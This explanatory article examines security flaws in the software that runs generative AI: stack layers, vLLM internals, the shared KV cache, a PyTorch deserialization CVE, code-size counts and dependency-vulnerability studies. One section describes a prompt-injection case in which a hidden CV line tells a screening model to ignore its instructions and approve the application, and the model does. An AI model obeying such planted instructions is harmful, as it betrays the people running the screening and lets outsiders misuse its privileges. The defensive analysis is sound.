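# Software vulnerabilities in the code that generative AI systems run on

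## What software a generative AI system is made of

A generative AI system produces text, images or other material from a trained model surrounded by a great deal of ordinary software. Some of this software takes requests from users, and some moves numbers through graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The AI software stack is all the software needed to train or run a model, from the operating system up to the application. Like other software, the stack contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the system's owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's conversation or running commands on the server. How far these flaws differ from those in a web shop or a database is disputed.

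### A chat request, layer by layer

| Layer | What it does | Example | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | Handles users, conversations and tools | ChatGPT's application; one built with LangChain | Closed; LangChain itself is open |
| Inference engine | Loads a model and answers requests | vLLM | Open |
| Deep learning framework | Supplies the operations from which models are built | PyTorch | Open |
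| GPU libraries | Perform those operations fast on a GPU | CUTLASS and NCCL; cuDNN | Open; cuDNN mostly closed |
| GPU driver, user part | Lets programs address the GPU | CUDA driver | Closed |
| GPU driver, kernel part | Controls the GPU from inside the operating system | NVIDIA's open kernel modules | Open |
| Operating system | Runs everything above | Linux | Open |

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a parcel has left the warehouse. The web application checks who the customer is, puts the shop's instructions and the earlier conversation in front of the question, and sends the whole text to the inference engine.

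The engine consists of several programs. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a typical server with four GPUs runs six processes: one to handle web traffic, one "engine core" to schedule the work, and a worker for each GPU. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the code as it stood in August 2025. The request arrives through FastAPI and Uvicorn, two general-purpose Python packages that thousands of unrelated websites also use. The web process splits the text into tokens, the word fragments a model works with, and sends them over a socket to the engine core, where they wait in a queue. The workers run the model on the tokens to get a score for every possible next token. The engine picks one, appends it and runs the model again, normally adding one token per pass, until the answer is complete. The tokens go back over the socket to the web process, which converts them to text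 and sends it to the customer's browser.

The worker holds the model as a PyTorch object, and on each pass PyTorch calls GPU libraries to do the heavy arithmetic. NVIDIA lists CUTLASS, a toolkit for writing fast GPU routines, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs, among its open-source projects. But it ships most of cuDNN, a collection of neural-network building blocks, only in compiled form.

The driver is only partly open source. In 2022, NVIDIA began publishing the source code of the kernel part, which runs with the highest privileges on the machine. The company's installer now picks the open version by default, and it is the only version NVIDIA supports on GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards. NVIDIA stated in 2022 that the user-space part, which includes CUDA, remained closed, and heise online's *Nvidia prefers open source Linux kernel drivers from now on* reported the same when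 the default changed. Both parts must come from the same release, so an operator who wants a fix to the open part must also install a new copy of the closed part.

Answering the customer's question takes another step, because the model did not learn in training where this parcel is. The model first outputs text in an agreed format that names a tool, such as a parcel tracker, and gives an order number. vLLM includes parsers that turn this text into a structured call. It can also use outside libraries such as xgrammar to constrain the model's output to a grammar, so that the call is well formed. Software that a program needs but its developers did not write is called a dependency. Because the model only produces text, the web application runs the tracker, which is ordinary code that queries the warehouse database. The application then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything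 to the engine again, and the model generates the answer that the customer reads.

Training uses the same lower layers with different programs on top. In NVIDIA's version, the open-source packages NeMo and Megatron Core extend PyTorch or run alongside it, and spread the work over many machines. NVIDIA says they scale from a single GPU to clusters of a thousand nodes. NCCL carries the traffic between GPUs. The public does not send requests to a training cluster, but the cluster takes in data and code from outside and stores the finished model on its disks.

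### Shared memory and shared machinery

The GPU has to read all of the model's numbers from memory to produce one token, and for short texts this takes about as long for twenty users as for one. Engines therefore run many users' requests through the model in the same pass, as a batch. vLLM updates the batch after every pass so that new requests can join while older ones are still running, which is called continuous batching. The engine joins all the requests end to end into what Gordic calls a "super sequence". Position numbers and a mask, which marks the tokens that may influence one another, confine each request to its own text.

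The users also share memory. When a model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for that token, a key and a value, which every later token in the conversation draws on. The KV cache keeps these lists so that the engine need not compute them again for each new word. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, and for a standard model one block takes up, in each layer,

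2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

The 2 stands for key and value, and heads are parallel units within a layer. With 8 heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers, a block takes 65,536 bytes per layer. Over 32 layers, each block takes 2 megabytes, so a conversation of 1,600 tokens fills about 200 megabytes.

All blocks come from one pool. A request of 17 tokens receives two blocks, and a table records which blocks belong to which request. When the request ends, its blocks return to the pool and are reused for the next user's text. If no blocks are free, the engine may evict a lower-priority request and redo its computation later, so a few users with very long prompts can slow down everyone else.

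Some blocks serve several users at once. Many requests to the shop's chatbot open with the same instructions, and by default vLLM keeps the blocks for that opening and reuses them for any later request that begins identically. It identifies each block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's 16 tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. If an operator mixes a "cache salt" into the first fingerprint, only requests with the same salt share blocks. Without a salt, an answer that starts unusually fast may suggest that someone else has recently sent the same opening.

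The program keeps its users' data separate with tables, masks and fingerprints. The operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's memory, but it does not separate these users' data, because one program holds all of it. One wrong entry in a block table could put part of one customer's conversation into another's answer.

### Weights and code

The model itself consists of weights, the numbers that training produced. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and are spread over 16 GPUs at roughly 50 gigabytes apiece. To run the model, code has to build a PyTorch object of the right shape, fill in the weights and multiply by them. The code and the weights can be replaced separately, so a patch to vLLM protects every model that runs on it but doesn't change what those models learned.

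Files used to share models can contain code as well as numbers. PyTorch's traditional format relies on pickle, Python's method for storing program objects. Turning such a file back into objects, a step called deserialization, can run code that the file's author put there. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, therefore treat packaging as a separate stage in a model's life, when an attacker may tamper with the weights, the tokenizer or the code that comes with them.

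### What a vulnerability record contains

A flaw in exactly this loading step shows what a published record looks like. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers issued a security advisory, a public notice that names a vulnerability, the versions affected and the fix. It concerned `torch.load`, the function that reads a saved model, and a setting called `weights_only`, which was supposed to make untrusted files safe to open. A malicious file could run commands in spite of the setting. The record has these parts:

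- **Identifier:** CVE-2025-32434. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international programme that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The programme authorises organisations, often the maker of the product, to assign the numbers.
- **Weakness type:** CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. CWE is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, and thousands of unrelated products share this entry.
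- **Severity:** a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. The score follows from a fixed set of questions, among them whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much damage they can do. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.
- **Affected versions:** PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier.
- **Fix:** upgrade to 2.6.0.

A CVSS score of this kind describes the flaw in general, regardless of whether a particular company opens model files from strangers.

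Most bugs never receive a CVE record. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 929 bugs from five open-source engines, including vLLM, by symptom: crashes, wrong output, failed features, poor performance, hangs and silent errors. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a defect should count as a vulnerability only if it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or otherwise breaches a security policy. A crash during installation is therefore just a bug, but a crash that any stranger can trigger with a single odd request is probably a vulnerability. The rules also tell CNAs to count insecure default settings, though they describe such cases as open to dispute.

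### Software flaws and unwanted behaviour

A chatbot can invent a refund policy even if every line of code in the stack is correct. The fault lies in what the model learned, and the remedy is more training or a different model. The same is true of most jailbreaks, in which a user's prompts lead a model to break its safety rules. Both are unwanted model behaviour, which differs from a software flaw in how it is repaired.

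The output alone does not always show which of the two has occurred. Liu and colleagues found that bugs in the engines could produce incoherent sentences, endless repetition and answers of abnormal length, which a user would naturally blame on the model.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. It means putting text into a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model does so.

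Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges.

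So far this looks like behaviour, because no programmer made a mistake that a patch could correct, and the damage is one undeserved interview. But if the same system can also send email and edit the personnel database, the hidden line can make it do both. That gives an outsider powers the owner never granted, which fits the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability quite well. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise observe that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

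This time the software can also be repaired. David C recommends ordinary, predictable code that limits what the system can do, and passes on the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The model is still just as easy to fool, but the hidden line no longer reaches the database. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute that weakness to the model and the missing limit to the software. The CVE rules similarly advise against counting a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. On a plain reading, a new wording that gets past a prompt-injection filter would not qualify, but a missing permission check on the email tool could.

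### The claim in four parts

People who regard the AI software stack as a security problem of its own usually have several things in mind at once:

1. **Size.** The stack runs to millions of lines of code, more than anyone can review.
2. **Dependencies.** Each project relies on outside software, which relies on more outside software in turn. A dependency that comes in through another one is called transitive.
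3. **New classes of flaw.** Model files, caches that strangers share and prompts that act as commands create weaknesses that older software did not have.
4. **Difficulty of finding and disclosing flaws.** Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models, judged it infeasible to verify such large and fast-changing codebases. On disclosure, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' reporting policies, treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct enough to need rules of their own.

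Each part could be true without the others. For example, a very large program may be well tested, and a small one with no dependencies may still let an attacker take control of the machine it runs on by sending it a file.

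## Counting the code: how AI software compares in size with conventional software

Programmers usually measure a program's size in lines of source code. The unit is crude, but it gives some idea of how much work a review would take, because reviewers read code line by line.

A program's line count depends on the counting tool. The simplest one, `wc`, counts every line of every file, including data and documentation. Others, such as cloc, tokei and scc, recognise programming languages and separate code from comments and blank lines. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk ran all four on one copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, taken from the first test release of version 7.2 in June 2026.

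| Tool | All lines | Code lines |
|---|---|---|
| wc | 43,179,595 | Does not separate them |
| tokei | 42,584,526 | 32,359,896 |
| scc | 42,582,367 | 32,451,089 |
| cloc | 40,416,242 | 30,509,981 |

cloc comes out lower because by default it does not recognise Device Tree files, which describe hardware to the kernel. A headline about 43 million lines and an article that gives 30 million can therefore refer to the same kernel. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) even credits the 43 million to cloc, although in sk's test only `wc` reached it.

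### The counts and who made them

The most precise line counts for deep learning frameworks come from OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, which compares PyTorch and TensorFlow with OpenNN, a competing C++ library of about 35,000 lines. OpenNN's makers have an interest in making the other two look big, but they explain their method. They ran cloc, kept only code lines, and left out tests, examples, documentation and third-party code. They also left out PyTorch's Python layer because OpenNN has no equivalent, so the count understates PyTorch's size.

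The PyTorch figure is fairly well supported. OpenNN's numbers for the four directories add up to 834,322, three lines more than its stated total. Factory's *PyTorch overview*, generated from the repository by the company's software, gives about 800,000 lines of C++, 390,000 of C++ headers, 110,000 of CUDA code for the GPU and 570,000 of Python. Its C++ and header counts together exceed OpenNN's total by some 350,000 lines, probably because Factory excluded only third-party code and so counted the tests. The TensorFlow figure comes from OpenNN alone. It is the same with and without GPU code, perhaps because cloc counts TensorFlow's GPU files as ordinary C++ because of their names.

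Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), an appraisal for investors, counts 785,645 lines of Python in vLLM. This total probably includes the 256,108 lines of tests that it mentions separately. The assessment has no row for CUDA, so it misses at least some of the routines that vLLM runs on the GPU. The figures for the other open-source projects are round numbers from the projects themselves. LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) gives one for SGLang, an inference engine that competes with vLLM, and Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) gives one for Transformers, a library of model definitions that vLLM relies on.

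Companies seldom publish the source code of their closed products, but Anthropic accidentally released the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the company had uploaded the original source along with the finished program to npm, a public site for JavaScript packages. Anthropic confirmed the leak and attributed it to a packaging error. The files contained the "harness", the software that instructs the model in using tools and limits what it does with them, but no model weights.

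At the other extreme, The Biggish's *Nano-vLLM distills inference engine design into 1,200 lines of readable Python* describes a working engine whose code a person could read in an afternoon.

Two sources besides the kernel give figures for conventional software. In 2016, Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg described the single repository that held most of the company's code. The auditing firm Black Duck examines commercial software, often before one company buys another, and sells products for managing the risks it finds. Its *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) covers 947 codebases but counts files instead of lines.

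| Software | Version or date | Scope | Source and tool | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.12 | Native code (C and C++) | OpenNN, cloc | 834,319 code lines; 920,576 with GPU code |
| TensorFlow | 2.21 | Native code | OpenNN, cloc | 1,792,182 code lines |
| Transformers | October 2025 | Python | Hugging Face, no tool named | About 1 million lines |
| vLLM | April 2026 | Python, probably with tests | Codeego, no tool named | 785,645 lines |
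| SGLang | December 2025 | Python | LMSYS, no tool named | Nearly 300,000 lines |
| Claude Code | March 2026 | Leaked source | Nolan, no tool named | About 500,000 lines in 1,900 files |
| Nano-vLLM | 2025 | Python | The Biggish, no tool named | About 1,200 lines |
| Linux kernel | 7.2, first test release | Whole source tree | sk, cloc | 30,509,981 code lines in 82,309 files |
| Google's repository | 2015 | All source files | Potvin and Levenberg | About 2 billion lines in 9 million files |
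| Commercial codebases | November 2024 to October 2025 | 947 audits, open-source parts included | Black Duck, own tools | Mean 84,499 files; median 21,672 |

### Comparing like with like

The PyTorch and kernel counts are the most comparable, since both come from cloc and leave out comments and blank lines. PyTorch's native code is 2.7% of the size of the kernel's code, or 3.0% with the GPU code. The kernel total includes about half a million lines each of JSON data and documentation text, which slightly inflages it. The kernel's C files and headers alone come to 28.0 million lines. PyTorch's C and C++ code is 3.0% of that size, and TensorFlow's is 6.4%.

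The inference engines and Claude Code are even smaller. Without its tests, vLLM would have roughly 530,000 lines of Python, slightly more than Claude Code. Google's repository a decade ago was dozens of times larger than today's kernel. It held thousands of separate programs, so it is a better guide to how much code one company can manage than to the size of one product.

Comparison by files is harder to interpret. The average audited codebase has about as many files as the Linux kernel, but a few very large codebases raise that average, and the median is only a quarter as many. Claude Code's 1,900 files are about 9% of the median. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Black Duck includes the open-source code that companies have built into their products, while the leaked files were mainly Anthropic's own work. Still, no AI program in the table, including TensorFlow, the largest, is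 unusually large by the standards of conventional software.

### How far down the stack goes

People who object to the size of AI software usually mean the whole stack, however, which contains several such programs. If the shop's chatbot runs on vLLM, the AI-specific part includes roughly 0.92 million lines of PyTorch's native code, 0.57 million of its Python, 0.79 million of vLLM and 1 million of Transformers. The total is about 3.3 million lines, before adding the web application or any smaller package. This sum mixes code lines with other counts and includes some tests, so it could easily be off by several hundred thousand, but "millions of lines" is still correct.

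Including Linux raises the total to about 34 million lines, nine-tenths of which are the kernel. Describing the AI stack as tens of millions of lines is a fair account of what an operator depends on, but it doesn't show that AI systems are unusually large, because Linux also runs the shop's website and its warehouse database.

Graphics drivers are harder to classify as AI or conventional software. The largest driver in the kernel is AMD's, at about 6.35 million lines by sk's account. *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* breaks down a slightly earlier version into 5.2 million lines of code and the rest comments and blanks. That is more than five times the size of PyTorch's native code. Much of it consists of program-generated header files listing each graphics chip's registers, the small slots through which software controls the hardware. The driver serves both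 computer games and language models, and counting it as AI software would make the AI total much larger, mainly by adding long lists of hardware addresses.

Any one server also runs only a small fraction of the Linux kernel's more than 40 million lines. NVIDIA's driver has its own repository, so a chatbot on NVIDIA GPUs doesn't run AMD's 6 million lines. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* notes that the code specific to x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, comes to less than half a million lines, and that many drivers load only when the matching device is present.

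The counts leave out some code that does run. Outsiders cannot count the lines in the closed parts of NVIDIA's driver and of cuDNN, or in the programs that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use to train their models and serve them on their own machines. Claude Code's half a million lines are the part that a customer installs, and the leak does not show whether the software on Anthropic's servers is larger or smaller.

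### Generated, repeated and idle code

A count of the code in Transformers depends heavily on what the count is for. Hugging Face deliberately repeats code in the library so that a user can read each model from top to bottom in a single file. One short function, which helps a model keep track of word order, appears in more than 70 files.

To limit the work, the maintainers now write a short "modular" file for many models, which can reuse code from existing models. For instance, a developer defines one component of the model GLM in two lines stating that it is the same as a component of another model, Phi-3. A program expands these lines into the full code, which the library runs. Before this change, the model files grew by about 362 lines a day. Since then, the rate has been about 25 lines a day, counting only the short files.

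Hugging Face calls the smaller count "effective" lines. It is a sensible measure of maintenance, because nobody edits the expanded files by hand, but an attacker would target the expanded code. A single mistake in a function that 70 files share would produce 70 findings when a program scans the library.

Much of the large engines' code is there to support a wider range of uses and hardware than the small ones do. Nano-vLLM reaches about 90% of vLLM's throughput in favourable conditions, according to The Biggish. Like vLLM, it shares cached text between requests, splits a model over several GPUs and manages memory in blocks. But it can't start processing one prompt while generating the answer to another, and it lacks the code for unusual cases and hardware.

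SGLang's developers wrote Mini-SGLang, which has about 5,000 lines of code, to teach newcomers and let researchers try out ideas. LMSYS compared it with the full engine by replaying 1,000 requests to one model on four GPUs, with the reuse of earlier prompts turned off in both. The two were almost equally fast, though the full engine has 60 times as much code. Most of that code supports other models, chips and features.

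An operator who serves one model on one kind of GPU therefore installs a lot of code that normally sits idle. An outsider may still be able to make that code run by sending a request that uses a rare option, or by supplying a model file that names an unusual architecture. Deleting the idle code would remove this risk, and AI has made it much cheaper to build a small engine for one purpose instead. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI models eight hours each to turn a minimal server into a fast one for a particular model, GPU setup and workload. Of 33 runs, 22 produced a server that passed the checks, and 13 of those beat the better of vLLM and SGLang on the value of the text served per dollar of GPU time.

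Such a server would presumably be shorter than vLLM, but it would have far fewer users to find its faults. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI models' own short tests could miss crashes that happened only when several requests interacted.

### Three counts of one leak

Line counts differ even for Claude Code, where everyone had the same files. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted development, gives roughly 512,000 lines, close to Nolan's figure. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a set of notes for users of a rival tool, gives 163,318. None of the three sources explains its counting method.

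Comments and blank lines can hardly explain the difference between 512,000 and 163,318 lines. They make up 24% of the kernel, and removing the same share from 512,000 would still leave about 390,000. The lower count probably excludes some of the files.

Lines also vary in length. According to the same notes, one file in the leak has 5,005 lines and takes up 875 kilobytes, or about 175 bytes a line, compared with an average of 37 in the kernel. The file may be an extreme case, but a reviewer who estimated the work from its line count would badly underestimate it.

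Another criticism in the notes is that 64,464 lines have no automated tests. But the absence of tests from the leak doesn't show that Anthropic had none. The code leaked through a source map, a file that links a finished program back to its original source, and developers normally leave tests out of the finished program.

A line of code also used to be some evidence of human attention because a person had to type it, but AI can now write it. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes another coding assistant, which has 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files and is larger than Claude Code on any of the three counts. One developer built and maintains it. In the paper's case study, an AI agent removed a basic design assumption across 189 files, and no human reviewed the code.

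### Does more code mean more vulnerabilities?

Common sense and most of the research suggest that software with more code tends to have more vulnerabilities. For *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub ran CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for likely flaws without running it, on five years of changes to several thousand popular open-source projects. The number of warnings rose with the amount of code, and a line from 2020 was as likely to trigger one as a line from 2016. However, many such warnings turn out to be harmless.

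Vulnerabilities also seem to increase with complexity. *On the Relationship between Software Complexity and Security* (2020) cites a study of 52 Firefox releases in which more complex code tended to have more vulnerabilities. But complex code also tends to be long, and *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) raises the possibility that many measures of complexity predict vulnerabilities only because they rise with code size.

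It is tempting to go one step further and multiply:

expected vulnerabilities = thousands of lines × vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

Estimates of the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code vary widely. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) examined four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found about one CVE for every thousand lines that its developers had added. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) studied Tomcat, a web server, and found 0.07 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, while a model in the same paper had predicted 0.006.

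The OpenSSL rate gives 834 vulnerabilities for PyTorch's 834,319 lines of native code, the Tomcat rate gives 58, and the predicted rate gives 5. All three estimates are barely defensible, and none is much better than the others.

Part of the spread comes from how vulnerabilities and lines are counted. Tomcat had 24 published vulnerabilities, but the study counted only the 11 rated moderate or important. It also divided by 151,509 source lines, although the full count was 306,675. Depending on these two choices, the result for the same program ranges from 0.04 to 0.16 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. The study also questions whether vulnerabilities per line is a suitable measure.

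A more serious problem is that a published record includes only the flaws people have found, and they find more when they look harder. Many researchers examined OpenSSL after the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read a server's memory, and this may have raised its rate of recorded flaws. The Linux kernel is an even clearer case. Black Duck reports that the kernel's CVEs rose from 290 in 2023 to more than 3,500 in 2024 because its developers had begun to assign the CVE numbers themselves.

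The number has since risen again. According to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, developers fixed around 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from 7.0 onwards, and more than 1,500 in 7.2. The article connects the rise with generative AI, which people now use to search the code. The kernel grew much more slowly over the same period, so a rate calculated in 2023 would have been badly wrong by 2024 and worse by 2026.

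The kind of code matters as well. OpenSSL is largely C code that handles messages from untrusted sources, and a small mistake in C can let an attacker overwrite memory. Most of vLLM is Python, which prevents that mistake but allows others, such as loading an unsafe file. AMD's generated register lists contain very little that an attacker could exploit. A component of any length with a machine-checked proof of some property has no flaws that violate that property, provided the proof covers the right thing.

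Size is a reasonable guide to how much code there is to inspect, and within one project more code probably means more flaws. But size can't show how many vulnerabilities PyTorch has, or that PyTorch is safer than Linux because it is 3% as large.

### A moving target

vLLM changes so quickly that a full review of its code would soon be out of date. Luu reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that the project merged 1,918 commits, or sets of changes, in June 2026, about 64 a day. New versions appear about every two weeks, so at June's pace each would contain about 900 commits. Codeego made its count in April, shortly before version 0.20, and by November Zhong and colleagues were testing version 0.28.

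Software outside AI can develop at this pace too. Luu considers it similar to the pace of PyTorch and of Kubernetes, a general-purpose system for managing servers. The Linux kernel gained about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2, more than all of Claude Code by most counts. But vLLM is much smaller than the kernel, so a given line of vLLM is probably less likely than a line of the kernel to remain at the end of the year.

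The project's defence is an elaborate test system of 266 jobs in 37 groups. For each proposed change, it runs the jobs that seem relevant. In June the jobs used 13 million minutes of machine time, or about 113 hours for every commit merged. Each night a program runs all the jobs, looks for new failures and tries to find the change that caused them. It proposes undoing about 1.5 changes a day, and correctly identifies both the failure and its cause about 70% of the time.

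Some faults still get past the tests. Version 0.20.0, in May 2026, needed two emergency patches within days. One fault broke the model gpt-oss when an operator split it across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and another made DeepSeek V4 much slower on a different NVIDIA system. Every test had passed because none ran those models from end to end on that hardware. The project now runs such end-to-end tests every night for 17 combinations of model and hardware, but it supports more than 1,000 model architectures, so most combinations still have no such test.

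In this kind of software, code can pass tests of its parts and still fail when the whole system runs. In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) turned recent changes to SGLang into 53 programming tasks and gave them to AI agents. The original solutions had a median of 553 changed lines over seven files, though some were much smaller. On the 19 tasks that included a test with a real model on a running server, 69.4% of the agents' patches passed all the other tests, but only 45.9% passed that one too, so about a third of the patches that looked correct were broken. LMSYS similarly warns that human researchers can easily violate an unwritten assumption when they add code to SGLang.

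None of these faults was a vulnerability, and vulnerabilities are usually harder to catch with tests. A test normally checks that the program does what an honest user wants. A server with a missing permission check can pass that test and still let other users do things they shouldn't be allowed to do. In April 2026, Codeego found no automated security scanning in vLLM's test system and named this as one of two problems that needed immediate attention.

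It also stated that the tests cover about 75% of the code. Luu, who works on the test system, is more cautious. Measuring coverage is still on the project's to-do list, and the project chooses tests for each change using a list that people maintain by hand, which Luu says goes out of date quickly.

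## Tracing dependencies: what AI projects inherit from other people's code

vLLM's tests check the code that the project's own developers write, but an operator who installs vLLM also installs many packages by other people. Most of them come from PyPI, a public site where anyone can publish Python packages. A project names the packages it needs in a configuration file, giving either an exact version or a range. An installer called pip fetches them, then the packages that those packages need, and so on. Researchers can trace these dependencies by reading configuration files, by searching source code for the lines that load packages, or by taking apart the finished program. Each method misses something.

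### Fifty-two model repositories

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched the source code of 52 repositories for the packages it loads. (This is not the Liu group that sorted bugs in inference engines.) To find the repositories, they started with 72 language models that an earlier review had collected from 395 papers, looked for each model's code on GitHub, and added seven popular models that the review had missed. They then collected every `import` statement, the line with which a Python program loads a package, and found 482 packages. Of these, 94 belong to Python's standard library and 388 come from outside it.

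Sixty percent of the packages appear in only one repository, while PyTorch and a few standard modules each appear in more than 40. The method finds only the packages that a project loads directly. Black Duck reports that 64% of the open-source components in a typical commercial codebase are transitive, meaning that other components bring them in, so the 52 projects probably rely on far more than 388 outside packages.

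Liu and colleagues looked up all 482 packages in the database of Snyk, a security company, and found 890 known vulnerabilities. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of them. Django is a framework for building websites and Ansible is a tool for configuring servers, so neither has much to do with AI. The three make up 5.8% of the packages with any recorded vulnerability, so only about 52 of the 482 packages had one. The 890 vulnerabilities cover each package's whole history, including flaws in versions that none of the 52 projects used.

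The configuration files are better evidence of what the projects install. Of the 33 repositories with such a file, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability, which gives the paper's headline figure of 75.8%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of repositories with configuration files as 30, which would raise the share to 83%, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The 25 repositories make up 48% of all 52.

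Any of these percentages sounds worse than it is, because a long list is likely to contain at least one bad entry. The average file has about 12 entries. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

The rate per entry is more informative. Liu and colleagues found a vulnerable version in 23.2% of entries. The rate was 19.8% for entries that name an exact version and 28.5% for those that give a range. The figure for exact versions is more reliable, because the study counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it was. pip normally installs the newest version that a range allows, which may well contain the fix. StarCoder, a model for writing code, requires exact versions of Transformers and tqdm, a progress-bar package, and both versions have known flaws.

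The repositories are also old, created in 2021 on average and in 2019 for one of the three model families. Many of them accompany a research paper, and an exact version number in a dependency file mainly records what the researchers had installed at the time. Somebody can find a flaw in that version years later, so a "vulnerable" dependency doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a bad choice. Only 9 of the 52 projects had ever accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability. Some of the other 43 may be neglected, but others are finished. When maintainers did upgrade a faulty package, half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, although one took 502 days.

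The study gives good reason to update the packages in a five-year-old research release before installing it on a server. It is much weaker evidence about the engines and applications that companies run in 2026, because Liu and colleagues chose their sample by model.

### Fifty-six months

Liu and colleagues also measured the time from the release of the first affected version of a package to the public disclosure of the flaw. The median was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general in an earlier study of 1,396 vulnerability reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that people examine AI dependencies less closely than more mature packages.

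This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The AI group includes Django and Ansible, though both are mature, general-purpose packages. TensorFlow's flaws came in batches (one release fixed 117 minor ones), so a few events at one project can shift the median considerably. The later study also had more time to pick up flaws that take many years to find.

The date a flaw entered the code is often doubtful as well. A vulnerability record may list every version before the fix as affected because nobody has worked out when the flaw was introduced. Anyone who takes such a record literally will date the flaw to the program's first release.

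The AI dependencies did better on the timing of fixes. About 28% of their vulnerabilities were fixed only after disclosure, compared with about 41% in the general Python study, so an attacker reading the public notices would have had fewer unfixed flaws to choose from.

### Hubs in the network

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped a much larger set of packages. They collected 54,393 packages by searching PyPI and npm by keyword. They then used an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, to identify those that concerned language models from their descriptions, and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. This left 13,486 packages, connected by 28,704 dependencies. In a check of 270 packages, 94.8% of the classifications were correct.

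A quarter of the packages aren't connected to any other package on the map. The rest form 2,571 overlapping trees, each of which starts from one package and includes everything that builds on it, directly or indirectly. Half of the trees contain only two packages, while the largest contains 5,205. In 93% of the trees, the dependencies go no more than three steps deep.

Much of the map depends on a few packages. The package openai, which lets a program send requests to OpenAI's models, has 1,891 direct dependents. The package pandas, a general tool for working with tables of data, has 1,864, and Transformers has 1,043. About 2,485 other packages, or 18% of the map, depend on openai indirectly.

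Hu and colleagues then counted the packages that would inherit each of 180 known vulnerabilities. Most of the vulnerabilities came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software.

| Steps from the flawed package | Mean number of packages reached | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
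| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

A typical flaw spreads to far fewer packages than the hundreds you might expect from the means. Two steps out, the median is 5 packages and the mean is 142. The maximum at that distance, 1,043, is the same as the number of packages that depend directly on Transformers, so this one hub probably accounts for much of the mean.

A flaw in the hub can affect many other packages. CVE-2023-6730 is a deserialization flaw in versions of Transformers before 4.36.0, and Hu and colleagues trace it to 1,336 dependent packages, about a tenth of those in the map. They add that a package is vulnerable only if it calls the faulty function, and they did not check which ones do. For example, a package that uses Transformers to split text into tokens may never open an untrusted model file.

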